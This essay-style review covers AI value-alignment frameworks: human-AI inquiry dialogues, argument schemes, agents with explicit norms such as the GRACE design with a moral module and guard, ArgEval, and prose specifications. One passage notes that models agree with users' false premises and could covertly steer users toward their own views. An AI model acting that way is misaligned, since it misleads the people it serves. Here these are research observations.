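A person who takes part in the reasoning can catch some of these errors. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, argue for inquiry dialogues, in which a person and an AI system work out an answer together. The participants can build an argument jointly, and either can attack their own arguments, whereas in a persuasion dialogue each side tries to win.

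In their first example, an assistant offers a user beach holidays in Dubai and Miami. The user prefers Miami and, when asked why, cites an Amnesty International report on labour practices in Dubai. The argument from the report defeats the argument for Dubai, so the argument for Miami survives. The assistant also learns something about the user's values that it can apply to later trips.

In the second example, a user proposes banning abortion because all humans have a right to life. The assistant points out that a ban would violate a woman's right to choose, and the user replies that the right to life takes precedence. The assistant then asks for a reason, which opens that ranking to argument. If the user also supports the death penalty, the assistant can point out the inconsistency. The user might then restrict the principle to people who have not taken a life. The assistant's role is to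 explore the possible positions, including ones based on consequences, without pushing the user towards any of them.

Such dialogues need argument schemes designed for ethics, rules for completing half-stated arguments, and a formal account of reasoning about preferences. In 2024, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues found that language models could name the scheme behind an argument but confused similar schemes. The models also had trouble recognising which critical question an argument answered. By 2026, Henselmans and colleagues were relying on a model to name the scheme and to adapt the critical questions to each dilemma.

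Language models' readiness to agree with users may now be the greater obstacle. A model that accepts a user's framing will help build a tidy argument even on a false premise. A model could also steer a user towards its own view while appearing only to ask questions. Henselmans and colleagues cite evidence that leading systems are more persuasive than expert human debaters.

### Explicit beliefs and norms for today's agents

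Language models increasingly act as agents that book flights, send messages and deal with other agents. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, compare them with the older agents of multi-agent systems research, which had explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. They find that the newer agents have no explicit norms, no argumentation, and only a rudimentary ability to model what others believe.

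In one of their examples, you want to avoid a visitor, so your software agent asks the host's agent whether it knows when the visitor will arrive. You want an answer only if the host's agent already has the information, and you do not want it to ask the visitor. Older agents had different message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out", but a request in ordinary language may not make clear which is meant. A careful user could spell out the difference in English, but would have to think of it first.

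Dignum and Dignum propose starting with a traditional agent and using language models for specific parts of its work. The model would handle the details of a complex action, and the agent would check that the action had the expected result. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design of this kind and illustrates it with a therapy assistant. A moral module uses a logic of reasons and obligations to determine which types of action are permissible. The language model chooses the most effective response within those limits, and a guard blocks anything outside them.

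GRACE does not need every rule written in advance. When the assistant goes wrong, a human adviser or committee states what it should have done and gives a reason, which the moral module can apply to similar cases. But these reasons concern types of action, such as "assess the risk of self-harm", while the assistant produces sentences. The system therefore needs a way to decide whether a particular sentence counts as assessing the risk. If another language model decides this, its mistakes affect the result even when the logic is sound. Jahn and colleagues report proof-of-concept implementations and leave a full empirical evaluation for later.

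### Do the frameworks scale?

Even researchers who favour explicit reasoning admit that it has been hard to scale. Dignum and Dignum write that older agents were limited because people had to add all their knowledge by hand. Jahn and colleagues add that a fixed set of rules would have to capture the full moral complexity of a situation in advance, which is hardly possible for general-purpose systems. Leturc and Bonnet's transport example needed twelve hand-picked arguments to choose between four ways of travelling, while a chatbot may face questions on subjects as different as medicine, divorce and tax fraud.

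Developers now state norms and values in prose instead. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company wants its models to behave. People without training in logic can read and criticise such a document, and a model can apply it to cases that nobody listed. Zhu and Lazar's results support this approach, since even small models without any framework found most of the considerations that philosophers thought relevant.

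Written principles don't give a procedure that anyone can repeat for settling conflicts between them. When two principles conflict, a reader has only the model's own account of how it settled the conflict. Jahn and colleagues make this criticism of constitutional AI, a method that trains models on written principles. In a value-based framework, a reader can recalculate the result, or change one ranking and see how that affects it.

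Language models can also build a framework from written text. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) presents ArgEval, which uses language models to turn policy documents into a general graph of arguments for each possible decision. ArgEval then adapts these graphs to individual cases instead of building new ones. Someone who finds a mistake in a general graph can correct it for all later cases, so the amount of checking doesn't grow with the number of cases. This method suits tasks with a written policy and a known set of options, such as deciding when a hospital's software may disclose medical information. It works much less well for open-ended conversation, because nobody can list the possible decisions in advance.

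Prose can express notions that value-based frameworks cannot. "Tell the nurse if you know that the patient is in danger, and look it up if you are unsure" is a clear instruction that needs no modal operators. The difficulty is establishing whether the robot obeyed it. If an agent keeps an explicit list of beliefs, a reviewer can inspect what it took to be true at the time. With a language model, the reviewer may have only the explanation it wrote afterwards.
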